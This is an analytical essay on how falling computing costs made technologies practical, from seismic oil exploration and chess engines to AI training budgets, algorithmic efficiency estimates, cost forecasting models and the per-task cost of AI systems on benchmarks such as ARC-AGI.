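Oil exploration is perhaps the clearest case of a known method that became practical only when computing became affordable. In the late 1970s geophysicists knew the equations for mapping the rock below a site in three dimensions, but solving them would have taken too much computing. The method became usable in 1982. Thompson and colleagues report that it raises the chance of a successful well from about a third to 70%, and that an offshore well costs $650 million on average. At those figures, a company drills about 1.4 wells per success instead of three and saves roughly $1 billion, which helps explain why oil companies bought supercomputers more powerful than the one that forecasts American weather.

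The percentages in the table are weaker evidence than they look, because they only measure how closely performance followed computing power. If methods and computing power both improve steadily, performance will closely follow computing power even if better methods caused half the gain. Thompson and colleagues accept part of this, and credit computing together with the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They base their causal claim on engineers' experiments, such as giving a weather model two hours for a calculation that normally has to finish in one, and on the large sums that owners kept spending on computing. This is convincing evidence that more computing helps, but it doesn't show how much of the total gain computing caused.

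BP's results show how hard it is to separate the effects of two steady trends. Its computing power grew about 200,000-fold in 21 years. Taken literally, the fitted line implies that this growth added about 230 percentage points to the drilling success rate, which is possible only because the same fit subtracts 14 points a year as the easy sites run out. The protein estimate is weak for a different reason, which is that it rests on only five systems and those used different methods. Almost none of the 200 or so papers reported how much computing power they used.

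The Deep Blue team's rule that a tenfold increase in computing power adds 200 Elo points allows a rough check of how much computing contributed to progress in chess. Computing power in chess grew by 38% a year, which would add 28 points a year under this rule. Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, so computing would account for about three-quarters of the rise, if the rule describes the effect of speed on an unchanged program.

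### New programs on old machines

A more direct way to separate hardware from ideas is to run a new program at the speed of an old computer. Michael Hippke did this for chess in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). He limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a program from 2016, could examine, and used old benchmarks to find which computers would have been that slow. Stockfish played at Kasparov's level with 68 MIPS, about the speed of a desktop computer from 1994. By Moravec's conversion, that is around 1/40,000 of Deep Blue's computing power. Hippke estimates a smaller gain from better programs, between 100-fold and 1,000-fold, because he compares Stockfish with the ordinary chess programs of the 1990s.

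Hippke never ran Stockfish on the old machine. More importantly, the program would have been difficult or impossible to write in 1994. Volunteers improve Stockfish by testing each proposed change in thousands of games on modern computers. The 1994 machine could have played at champion level only with a program that took far more computing to develop than was available for the purpose at the time.

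Paul Christiano's *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021) raised a related doubt, that new programs may be better mainly on new hardware. Hippke ran the reverse test in response, in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). A program from the 1990s lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish, which made the gap impossible to measure, so he compared Stockfish versions from 2013 and 2021 instead. The older version needed 32 times as much computing to match the newer one, while a good home processor had become eight times faster. Hippke attributes 30–50% of the progress to computing. Counting in doublings gives a similar answer, with three from hardware and five from software. He tested only very fast games, so the split might differ at tournament speed.

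A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true, which is NP-hard in general but often manageable in practice. For *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) found a working PC from 1999 and gave three old and three new solvers 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number solved.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
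| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New hardware alone added 27 solved problems and new software alone added 41, but the two together added 138. About half of the improvement appeared only when a modern solver ran on a modern computer. Some problems are much harder than others, so the number solved is an uneven measure of progress, but a gap this large suggests that there may be no single figure for hardware's share. MapleSat, for example, which won a 2019 competition, solved 195 problems on the new machine and only 77 on the old one, fewer than either of the other modern solvers. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its designers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. They also had to choose problems small enough for the 1999 computer, which excluded many of the huge ones that people now use solvers for.

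### When revenue failed first

Expert systems were programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules, which programmers wrote after interviewing specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to check and complete customers' orders, and credited it with saving tens of millions of dollars a year. In the 1980s many other companies hoped for similar results, and some bought Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the main programming language of AI. These machines could cost around $100,000 each.

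Cheaper computing, which was expected to make AI practical, removed the main source of income for the companies that sold AI. The market for Lisp machines collapsed around 1987. By then a general-purpose Sun workstation cost about $10,000, by Moravec's figures, and ran Lisp well enough for most buyers. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt that year, and its larger rival Symbolics followed in 1993.

Expert systems also took a lot of labor to build and maintain, and faster machines did little to reduce it. Every rule took up the time of a specialist and a programmer, and someone had to revise the rules whenever a product or procedure changed. XCON was worth the work because Digital had so many orders to check, but for many buyers the benefits did not justify the upkeep. Programs that learn from examples would have cut the labor, but they needed more computing power and stored data than most companies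 had.

The crash came about three years before the power available to AI programs began to rise. Buyers of office computers, and later of video games, paid for the faster chips behind that rise, rather than buyers of AI products. AI researchers who had stayed in the field could use those chips. A collapse in revenue may delay a technology much less if customers in other markets are paying to make its main input cheaper.

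The best-known cases overstate what cheaper machines can do, because people write histories of solved problems. The history of machine translation also looks different depending on when it is written. In the 1950s the United States paid for a large project to translate Russian scientific papers by machine, at a time when AI centers had some of the biggest computers in existence, but by 1960 the results had disappointed nearly everyone. An observer in 1970 would have said that the problem had plenty of money but no method. Machines now translate well, but more computing power alone probably doesn't explain why, because there is little reason to think that the procedures of the 1950s would work on today's computers.

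## How fast the cost of computing and training has changed

Developers now train their largest language models with about 10,000 times as much computation as in 2020. Cheaper chips account for roughly a factor of ten. Nearly all the rest came from spending more money to run more chips for longer.

### Computation per dollar

Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* covers 24 types of AI chip sold from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total peak performance of all the chips sold by their total cost in constant 2025 dollars, so types that sold more units count for more. Performance is measured as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not increase it.

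Performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), but unevenly. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The price of any one chip fell much more slowly. An H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. Most of the gain comes from new chips that cost more but do far more work. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, or 37 times the performance per dollar. That is also about 49% a year over nine years, so the Blackwell jump may not badly distort the short series.

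These are peak speeds from specification sheets, and real programs run slower. The series also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what the companies pay their manufacturers, but Nvidia's at what customers pay, which includes Nvidia's large profit. This is partly why Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar. A company that designs its own chips can therefore afford a larger training run than a competitor that spends the same amount on Nvidia's chips.

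### The cost of the largest runs

A training run uses up only part of its chips' useful life, so its cost depends on how one spreads the purchase price over that life. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the value the chips lost during each run, plus networking and electricity. It assumes that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year because newer chips do the same work for less. The paper covers 41 models released from late 2015 to the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release.

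On this measure, the cost of the largest runs grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices were roughly twice as high for a typical run but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. The estimated growth rate is therefore more reliable than the estimated cost of any one model.

GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million by the first method, but the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The smaller figure is better for deciding whether the model was worth training, and the larger one shows how much capital someone had to commit. Neither includes failed experiments or salaries. Cottier and colleagues examined the full development of four models, including GPT-4, and found that research staff, including their pay in shares, accounted for 29–49% of the cost and electricity for only 2–6%.

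Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their trend implies about $500 million in early 2026, which matches the estimate in the *International AI Safety Report*, though the two figures may not be independent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives a faster growth rate of 3.5-fold a year. Extrapolating from GPT-4 at that rate gives about $1.5 billion in early 2026. The two rates may describe different sets of models, but the gap between them also shows that even past growth in cost is uncertain.

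The same Epoch AI dashboard reports that the training compute of the largest language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computation each year, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold to make up the difference:

5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4

Higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of the growth in computation, measured on a logarithmic scale. This share is approximate because the chip data start only in 2023. Older estimates show slower chip progress, which would make spending's share larger. With a flat budget, it would have taken about 23 years of falling chip prices to get the 10,000-fold increase in computation that developers got in less than six.

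In *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), now superseded, Epoch AI expected spending to grow more slowly. Its best guess was that the most expensive training run would cost $380 million in 2025 and that this cost would grow about 1.6-fold a year. It would pass $233 billion (1% of American output in 2021) in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. From the same starting point, growth of 3.5-fold a year would bring the cost to that sum around 2030, a decade earlier, though a run of that size may never happen.

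### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

Researchers have to infer gains in algorithmic efficiency from how much computation past models used and how well they performed. Companies often keep the amount of computation secret.

A simple way to estimate how fast the computation needed for a given level of performance falls is to choose a level, find successive AI models that reached it with less computation, and draw a line through them. Each line usually rests on a handful of models, and a few lines have implied absurd gains of 30,000-fold a year. The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to computation and date across many systems. This uses more data, but the result depends on the assumed relationship. In an Epoch AI review, the published estimates ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including their error bars.

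The best-known estimate, published by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in 2024, used the statistical approach. They analyzed hundreds of language models and found that the computation needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three a year, or 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. They assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could cut the estimated growth rate of efficiency to as little as a ninth.

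Long comparisons are also difficult because models soon get nearly every question right on a test, after which it can't distinguish between them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They assumed that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability on that test, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Because some models took both old and new tests, the fit can compare GPT-2's successors with recent models that never took the same test.

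Ho and colleagues compared these capabilities with training compute and estimated an efficiency gain of about sixfold a year, with a range of roughly 1 (no progress) to 50. The method also reduces each model to a single number, although companies specialize. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better on a programming test than their overall capability predicted and worse on a test that used images.

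The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, gives a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis fitted trend lines through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached each capability level with the least computation so far. The median line implied a 16-fold gain in efficiency a year, and a weighted average implied about 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. A commenter on the post thought that gains of 16- to 26-fold were plausible for the cost of reaching a benchmark score but overstated progress in algorithms.

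Catch-up can be faster than other progress because a later developer can have its model learn from a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of the model it learned from and used about 3% of the training compute. MIRI's figures also include post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on text, which the 2024 estimate largely left out. Catch-up rates measure how fast a problem becomes cheap to solve after someone has solved it, so they are a poor guide to when the first developer will be able to afford to solve it.

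### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain with individual improvements. They removed improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but the improvements together gave only 7.9-fold because their benefits overlapped. Including published estimates for better data and other changes they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76-fold.

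They think the gap comes mainly from methods that, like the Transformer, save more at larger scale. Suppose an old method's loss above the floor falls as C⁻ˣ and a new method's falls as C⁻ʸ, where C is training compute and y is larger than x. If the old method uses compute C, the new one can reach the same loss with C/f, where

f = k × C^(1 − x/y)

and k is a constant. With invented exponents of 0.06 and 0.09, f grows as the cube root of C, so the saving is ten times as large when a developer has a thousand times the compute. A small experiment would make such a method look unimpressive.

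Gundlach and colleagues estimate that replacing LSTMs with Transformers reduced the training compute needed by a factor of 352 at a scale of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Switching from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's advice on dividing compute between model size and data reduced it by another factor of 3.7. Smaller improvements bring the total gain to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The two larger changes account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over a decade may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they assume for hardware.

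If this is right, much of the apparently steady invention comes from running a few good methods at ever larger scale, and efficiency gains would slow if spending on computation stopped growing. The measured gains also depend on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern Transformers appears to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing after an initial doubling when compared with plain Transformers.

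The estimate's main weakness is that it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments, which stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large error in the total. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past progress favored large scales, but suggests this was because researchers expected more compute and developed methods to suit it. In that case, researchers with flat budgets might have found more methods that work at small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* provides some evidence against this. It reviews past advances and finds that the largest ones needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

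Better training text may explain another part of the gain. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a 2026 experiment that compared improvements in model design since GPT-2 with improvements in public collections of training text. On what the article calls a naive reading, better text produced most of the progress from 2019 to 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which most web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, though the claimed gain for its best new collection was tenfold. These results are hard to reconcile, and neither is much evidence about the private data that companies use.

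The next table shows how much the choice of estimate changes the wait for a computation to become affordable. It assumes a constant budget, a computation that now costs 100 times that budget, and chips that keep improving by 49% a year.

| Basis for the efficiency gain | Gain per year | Years until affordable |
|---|---|---|
| No gain, cheaper chips only | None | 11.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | About 1.3× | 7 |
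| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | 2.1× | 4 |
| The 2024 statistical estimate | About 3× | 3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | About 6× | 2 |
| Epoch AI reviewer's best guess | About 10× | 1.7 |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 16–60× | 1–1.5 |

The reviewer's best guess has an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold, which includes most of the other rows. The price of using finished models is a loose check on these estimates. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Dividing by 1.49 to remove the effect of better chips leaves about 3- to 7-fold, but competition between sellers can also lower prices, and saving computation when using a model is different from saving it in training.

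### Extrapolating a cost curve

Forecasters usually extend these trends with one of two rules. Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, it states that cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost now × e^(μt)

where μ is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. Wright's law instead ties cost to experience, so that each doubling of all the units ever produced lowers the cost by the same percentage.

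When production grows at a steady rate, the two laws give the same curve, and historical data rarely distinguish between them. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size.

Wright's law and Moore's law would give different predictions if growth in chip production slowed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year. If that growth causes the 49% annual improvement in performance per dollar, each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost of computation by about 26%. If output growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, Wright's law would predict gains of only 19% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 49%. A fall in investment would therefore do more damage under Wright's law, because it would slow the improvement in performance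 per dollar as well as shrink budgets.

Neither rule by itself gives an error band. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's change is the average trend μ plus a random shock n(t). An ordinary trend line assumes that cost will return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk the shock is permanent, and later shocks add to it. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

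K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from accumulated shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the trend, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. Farmer and Lafond tested the method by making thousands of forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies, and the errors grew much as the formula predicts. They had excluded 13 other technologies that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. The error bands are therefore a fair guide only for a technology that has already been getting cheaper.

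Estimates from 38 years of transistor prices give a drift of −0.50 (a fall in cost of about 39% a year) and yearly shocks of 0.24. Suppose a computation costs $100 million today and its cost changes in the same way.

| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $61 million | $40–91 million |
| 5 | $8.2 million | $3.1–22 million |
| 10 | $670,000 | $160,000–2.9 million |

A developer with $10 million could expect to afford the computation after about 4.6 years, but the band runs from about three years to seven. The calculation leaves out a tendency for one year's shock to carry into the next. Including it would widen the ten-year band from a factor of about four on either side of the central forecast to about five.

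Transistors have an unusually long price record. With only five past yearly changes, the typical error in a ten-year forecast, measured in logarithms, would be about twice as large. Epoch AI's chip series covers three years, and its interval of 36–66% reflects uncertainty about past growth but not future shocks.

### Supply limits in 2026

Memory prices have since risen sharply. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* estimated that contract prices for two common kinds of memory were on course to reach about four and five times their year-earlier levels in the first quarter of 2026. In Farmer and Lafond's data, DRAM, the main working memory in computers, has a drift of −0.45 and yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.38. A four- or fivefold rise is therefore a shock of about five standard deviations, which their model would produce less than once in a million years. Contract prices for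 particular products may vary more than the long-run DRAM series, but the model's error band still looks much too narrow for a shortage like this.

Server makers raised their prices by more than the added cost of the memory. According to SemiAnalysis, this led some data-center operators to delay or abandon projects, which further reduced the supply of computing. The shortage may continue, as server memory prices will keep rising through the second half of 2027 according to a forecast by the research firm TrendForce, cited by the cloud marketplace Akash Network. If new factories eventually bring prices back down, a trend line will have modeled this episode better than the random walk, which will have been too pessimistic.

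Electricity is only 2–6% of the cost of a model, so doubling its price would barely change the total, but a developer who can't get a large enough connection can't run the chips. Epoch AI puts the largest data centers at nearly a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and expects the growth in computing to continue through 2030. Cottier and colleagues warned in 2024 that finding enough power could become a bottleneck. SemiAnalysis reports sharp price rises for gas turbines and data-center space, which is consistent with that warning but doesn't show how much electricity shortages have limited computing.

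The reversal is clearest in rental prices, which had been falling. Crosley (2025) reported in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, a post for the infrastructure company Introl, that the price of renting an H100 had dropped from a peak of $8 an hour to between $2.85 and $3.50. A separate price index fell from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025. But SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, an increase of 38%. The chip should have lost about 13% of its value in those five months under the depreciation rule that Cottier and colleagues used.

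After the price rise, a fixed budget for renting H100s bought 28% less computation, which canceled out about ten months of normal progress in chips. Capacity without a long contract had sold out. In August 2026, Akash Network put the median price of an H100 without such a contract at $3.38 an hour. That figure can't be compared directly with one-year contract prices, so it is unclear whether prices were still rising by then.

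Epoch AI's series misses most of this increase because it ends in 2025 and covers only the price of the chip or module, not the rest of the server, where much of the increase occurred. Akash Network also cites press reports that Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems shipping in early 2027 will cost 15–17% more. Computation per dollar could still improve if the new chips' performance rises by more than their price, but a developer who planned on a steady improvement of 49% a year would have run short of money in 2026.

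## What it costs to have AI complete one hard task

Between December 2024 and February 2026, the cost for an AI system to solve one puzzle from a well-known reasoning test fell from $4,560 to $0.52. Better chips explain very little of this drop, because at the rate Epoch AI measured, a dollar would buy only about 60% more computation after fourteen months.

The test is ARC-AGI-1, which the researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The solver gets two attempts and no credit for a nearly correct answer. People take about 30 seconds on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test. Language models did badly for years, and GPT-4o scored only 5% in 2024.

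### From $4,560 to 52 cents

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes tests of a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 100 hidden puzzles. With 6 separate attempts at each puzzle, the preview scored 75.7% and cost $26 per puzzle. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and cost $4,560 per puzzle, about 175 times as much for a gain of about 12 percentage points.

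These prices are estimates, and nobody paid them. OpenAI had not put the o3 preview on sale, so ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens it used by another model's list price. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) quotes the first published cost, $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, about ten times as high, in March 2025, and to o3-pro's $80 per million in December 2025. At those three prices, the expensive setting costs roughly $3,400, $34,000 and $4,560 a puzzle.

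Customers never got the preview version of o3. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model, as ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* explains. The Decoder reported that the released model scored 41% at its low setting, compared with 76% for the preview at its low setting.

Later models scored higher at far lower cost. The figures below for GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 come from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the test. Those for Gemini 3 Pro come from *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), and thezvi quotes ARC Prize's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

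| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| o3 preview, 6 samples | December 2024 | 75.7% | $26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The yearly rate of decline depends mostly on which results one compares.

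| Comparison | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview at 87.5% to Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98% | 8,800× | about 2,400× |
| o3 preview at 87.5% to GPT-5.2 Pro at 90.5% | 390× | about 390× |
| o3 preview at 75.7% to Gemini 3 Pro at 75% | 53× | about 75× |
| o3 preview at 75.7% to Gemini 3.1 Pro at 98% | 50× | about 29× |

The 75-fold rate is probably the fairest, because the two scores are almost equal and neither system relied on a thousand attempts. But it would change to about 60-fold or 700-fold if the preview's tokens were priced at $60 or $600 per million instead of $80. Prices also vary widely at any one time, so comparing two arbitrarily chosen models can give almost any rate. The Decoder reported in April 2025 that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 21% for about five cents a puzzle, while o1-pro cost roughly $11 a puzzle for a similar score.

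Vahdati and colleagues attribute the 390-fold fall in cost largely to fewer parallel attempts rather than more efficient reasoning. The o3 preview's results partly support this, since cutting the samples from 1,024 to 6 reduced the cost by a factor of 175. But that cut also lowered o3's score by about 12 points, whereas GPT-5.2 Pro scored higher than o3 did at either setting without needing a thousand attempts, which is a real improvement for buyers.

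### Tuning to the test

A developer can also lower the cost per puzzle by training a model on similar puzzles in advance. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and then train the model on the reasoning that succeeded. After millions of such puzzles, the model may need little or no search to solve a new one.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, believe that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think, when given a puzzle as a grid of numbers, correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, though the prompt mentioned neither the test nor its colors. They can't say how much this familiarity helped. The o3 preview, the starting point, had some tuning too, since OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training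 puzzles.

Training of this kind moves the cost upfront, where the cost per puzzle doesn't include it. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on the training. That adds $100,000 per puzzle over a test of 100 puzzles, but only $1 per job over ten million similar jobs for customers. The low price is therefore realistic for work that customers need in bulk, but misleading for a problem that someone needs solved once.

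Looking at systems without tuning is one way to estimate its effect. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes software built around an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, with no added training on ARC puzzles. The cheaper version cost $0.25 a puzzle and was about as accurate as an earlier system that scored 77.1%, while a version at $0.62 scored nearly ten points higher. The o3 preview cost $26 a puzzle, so the cheaper version implies that the cost fell roughly 20-fold a year, and tuning by the system's builders can't account for the whole decline. The comparison is loose, because the systems faced different sets of puzzles and the open-weight model's developer may have trained it on similar material.

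Skill at the old puzzles at first carried over poorly to ARC-AGI-3, which replaces them with small games that come without instructions. The best models scored below 1% on it in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, could complete nearly all of the games in one of ARC Prize's setups. It also needed fewer moves than the human baseline, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By late November, ten entries on ARC Prize's *Results* page were tied at 98.5% on the old test.

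### Buying answers to unsolved problems

In September 2026, Epoch AI tested AI on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős. These are much harder than ARC puzzles, which all have known answers. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős problems with a limit of $300 or 72 hours per problem. All attempts together reportedly solved five and cost more than $220,000.

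The limited runs cost at most $20,400 in total, or $10,200 for each of their two solutions. All attempts together produced five solutions, at an average cost of at least $44,000 each. Spending more than ten times as much therefore produced two and a half times as many solutions, but five solutions are too few to fit a curve to.

A simple model shows why the returns fall so quickly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

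1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

and the expected cost of a solution is the cost of one attempt divided by p. At $300 an attempt, a problem with a 10% chance costs $3,000 on average, one with a 1% chance costs $30,000, and one with a 0.01% chance costs $3 million. Extra spending solves the easier problems first and leaves the rest. Real attempts are also not independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the later ones are worth less than the formula implies.

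The buyer doesn't know p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and learns little about it from failures. After n failures in a row, the buyer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n. A hundred failed attempts at $300 each would cost $30,000 and show that p is probably under 3%. If p is 2%, spending another $15,000 would probably be worthwhile, but p could also be zero because the model lacks some necessary idea.

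One reply to Ord's criticism of scaling is that a very expensive query might solve a research problem that a cheap one could not. In this experiment, more spending does seem to have produced a few solutions. For the other 63 problems, we can't tell from the results whether a solution would take more spending or whether this model would fail with any amount of computation.

### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

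The cost of a task is the number of tokens it takes multiplied by the price per token. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test. But the newest models cost more per token than earlier ones. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for GPT-5.1 and $14 for GPT-5.2, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. It charged $50 for GPT-6 Astra less than a year later.

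OpenAI justified the price increase for GPT-5.2 by arguing that the model needs fewer tokens for complex work. Something similar may apply to Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index at about 40% of the cost per task. Astra also matched Fable 5.1 on the company's coding agent index at about 60% of the cost per task, and used fewer tokens there than any other agent.

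Token counts alone are just as poor a guide. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on general office-like tasks, found that DeepSeek V3.2 used about twice as many tokens per attempt as Claude Opus 4.6 and cost a ninth as much. It also measured what a reliable result costs by running every task three times and counting only those that succeeded every time:

cost per reliable result = 3 × cost per attempt ÷ share of tasks solved all three times

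By this measure Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.31 and Opus 4.6 cost $2.67. Flash isn't necessarily the better choice, though, because it reliably solved 48.4% of tasks, compared with 70.8% for Opus. Three attempts at a task cost $0.15 with Flash and $1.89 with Opus. For an extra $1.74 per task, Opus reliably solves about 22 more tasks per hundred. That is worth the extra money if each failure costs the buyer more than about $7.80, which is the price of less than five minutes of a skilled person's time at $100 an hour.

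Spending more doesn't always help even before one counts failures. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) had coding agents create 3D objects and scenes in 145 tasks.

| Model | Overall score | Estimated cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 48.6 | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek | 57.5 | $0.45 or more |
| Sol | 66.0 | $1.01 |
| Astra | 63.9 | $5.58 |
| Opus | 62.3 | $21.17 |

Opus cost about 21 times as much as Sol and scored lower. The costs include only each task's final successful run, so a buyer whose agent failed first would pay more. Failed requests can also greatly increase the cost. One system for ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, cost $19.69 a puzzle in its developer's test and $38.99 in ARC Prize's. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to unreliable connections to the models. Even in the developer's test, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2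 failed.

*The Price of Progress* found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, but that the cost of running the newest models on benchmarks has risen. Both can be true because buyers move on to models with higher scores. In a hypothetical case, a task costs $10 this year and $2 next year, but next year's best model can also do a harder task for $30. Someone who repeats the old task saves 80%, while someone who always wants the best available result pays three times as much.

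*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that whether cost per task rises or falls depends on the period studied. On ARC-AGI-1, for example, one of the better systems of 2024 scored 53.6% at about $29 a puzzle. The o3 preview's best setting then raised the cost of a leading result about 160-fold, and within fourteen months that cost had fallen by a factor of 8,800. A study ending in December 2024 would have found a steep rise and one starting that month a steep fall, so neither trend would be safe to extrapolate.

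### Whether longer tasks cost more per hour

Toby Ord argues that the longer a task would take a person, the more an AI agent costs for each hour the person would have needed. If he is right, an agent that is much cheaper than a programmer for a ten-minute job could be more expensive than the programmer for a week-long job.

There are at least two reasons to expect this. An agent often has to process the record of its earlier steps again at each new one, so ten times as many steps can mean about a hundred times as much reading. Sellers reduce this cost by charging less for text the model has already processed (OpenAI gives a 90% discount for Astra), but the total still grows faster than the length of the task. Longer tasks also offer more chances to fail. If the risk of failure is constant over time, an agent with a 50% time horizon of H hours completes a task of h hours with probability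 2^(−h/H). When each attempt costs r dollars per hour of work and failed attempts have to start again, the expected cost of a success, per hour of work, is

r × 2^(h/H)

With an invented r of $5, this gives the following costs.

| Length of task | Cost per hour of work, 2-hour horizon | Cost per hour of work, 8-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $7 | $5.50 |
| 4 hours | $20 | $7 |
| 8 hours | $80 | $10 |
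| 16 hours | $1,280 | $20 |

The agent costs less than a person paid $100 an hour on tasks of up to H × log₂(100/5) hours, or about 4.3 times its time horizon. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the buyer can recognize failures at no cost.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026), is about how long such high costs last. In the invented example, Ord's claim holds for both agents because cost per hour rises down each column. But a 16-hour task costs 1/64 as much when the time horizon grows from two hours to eight.

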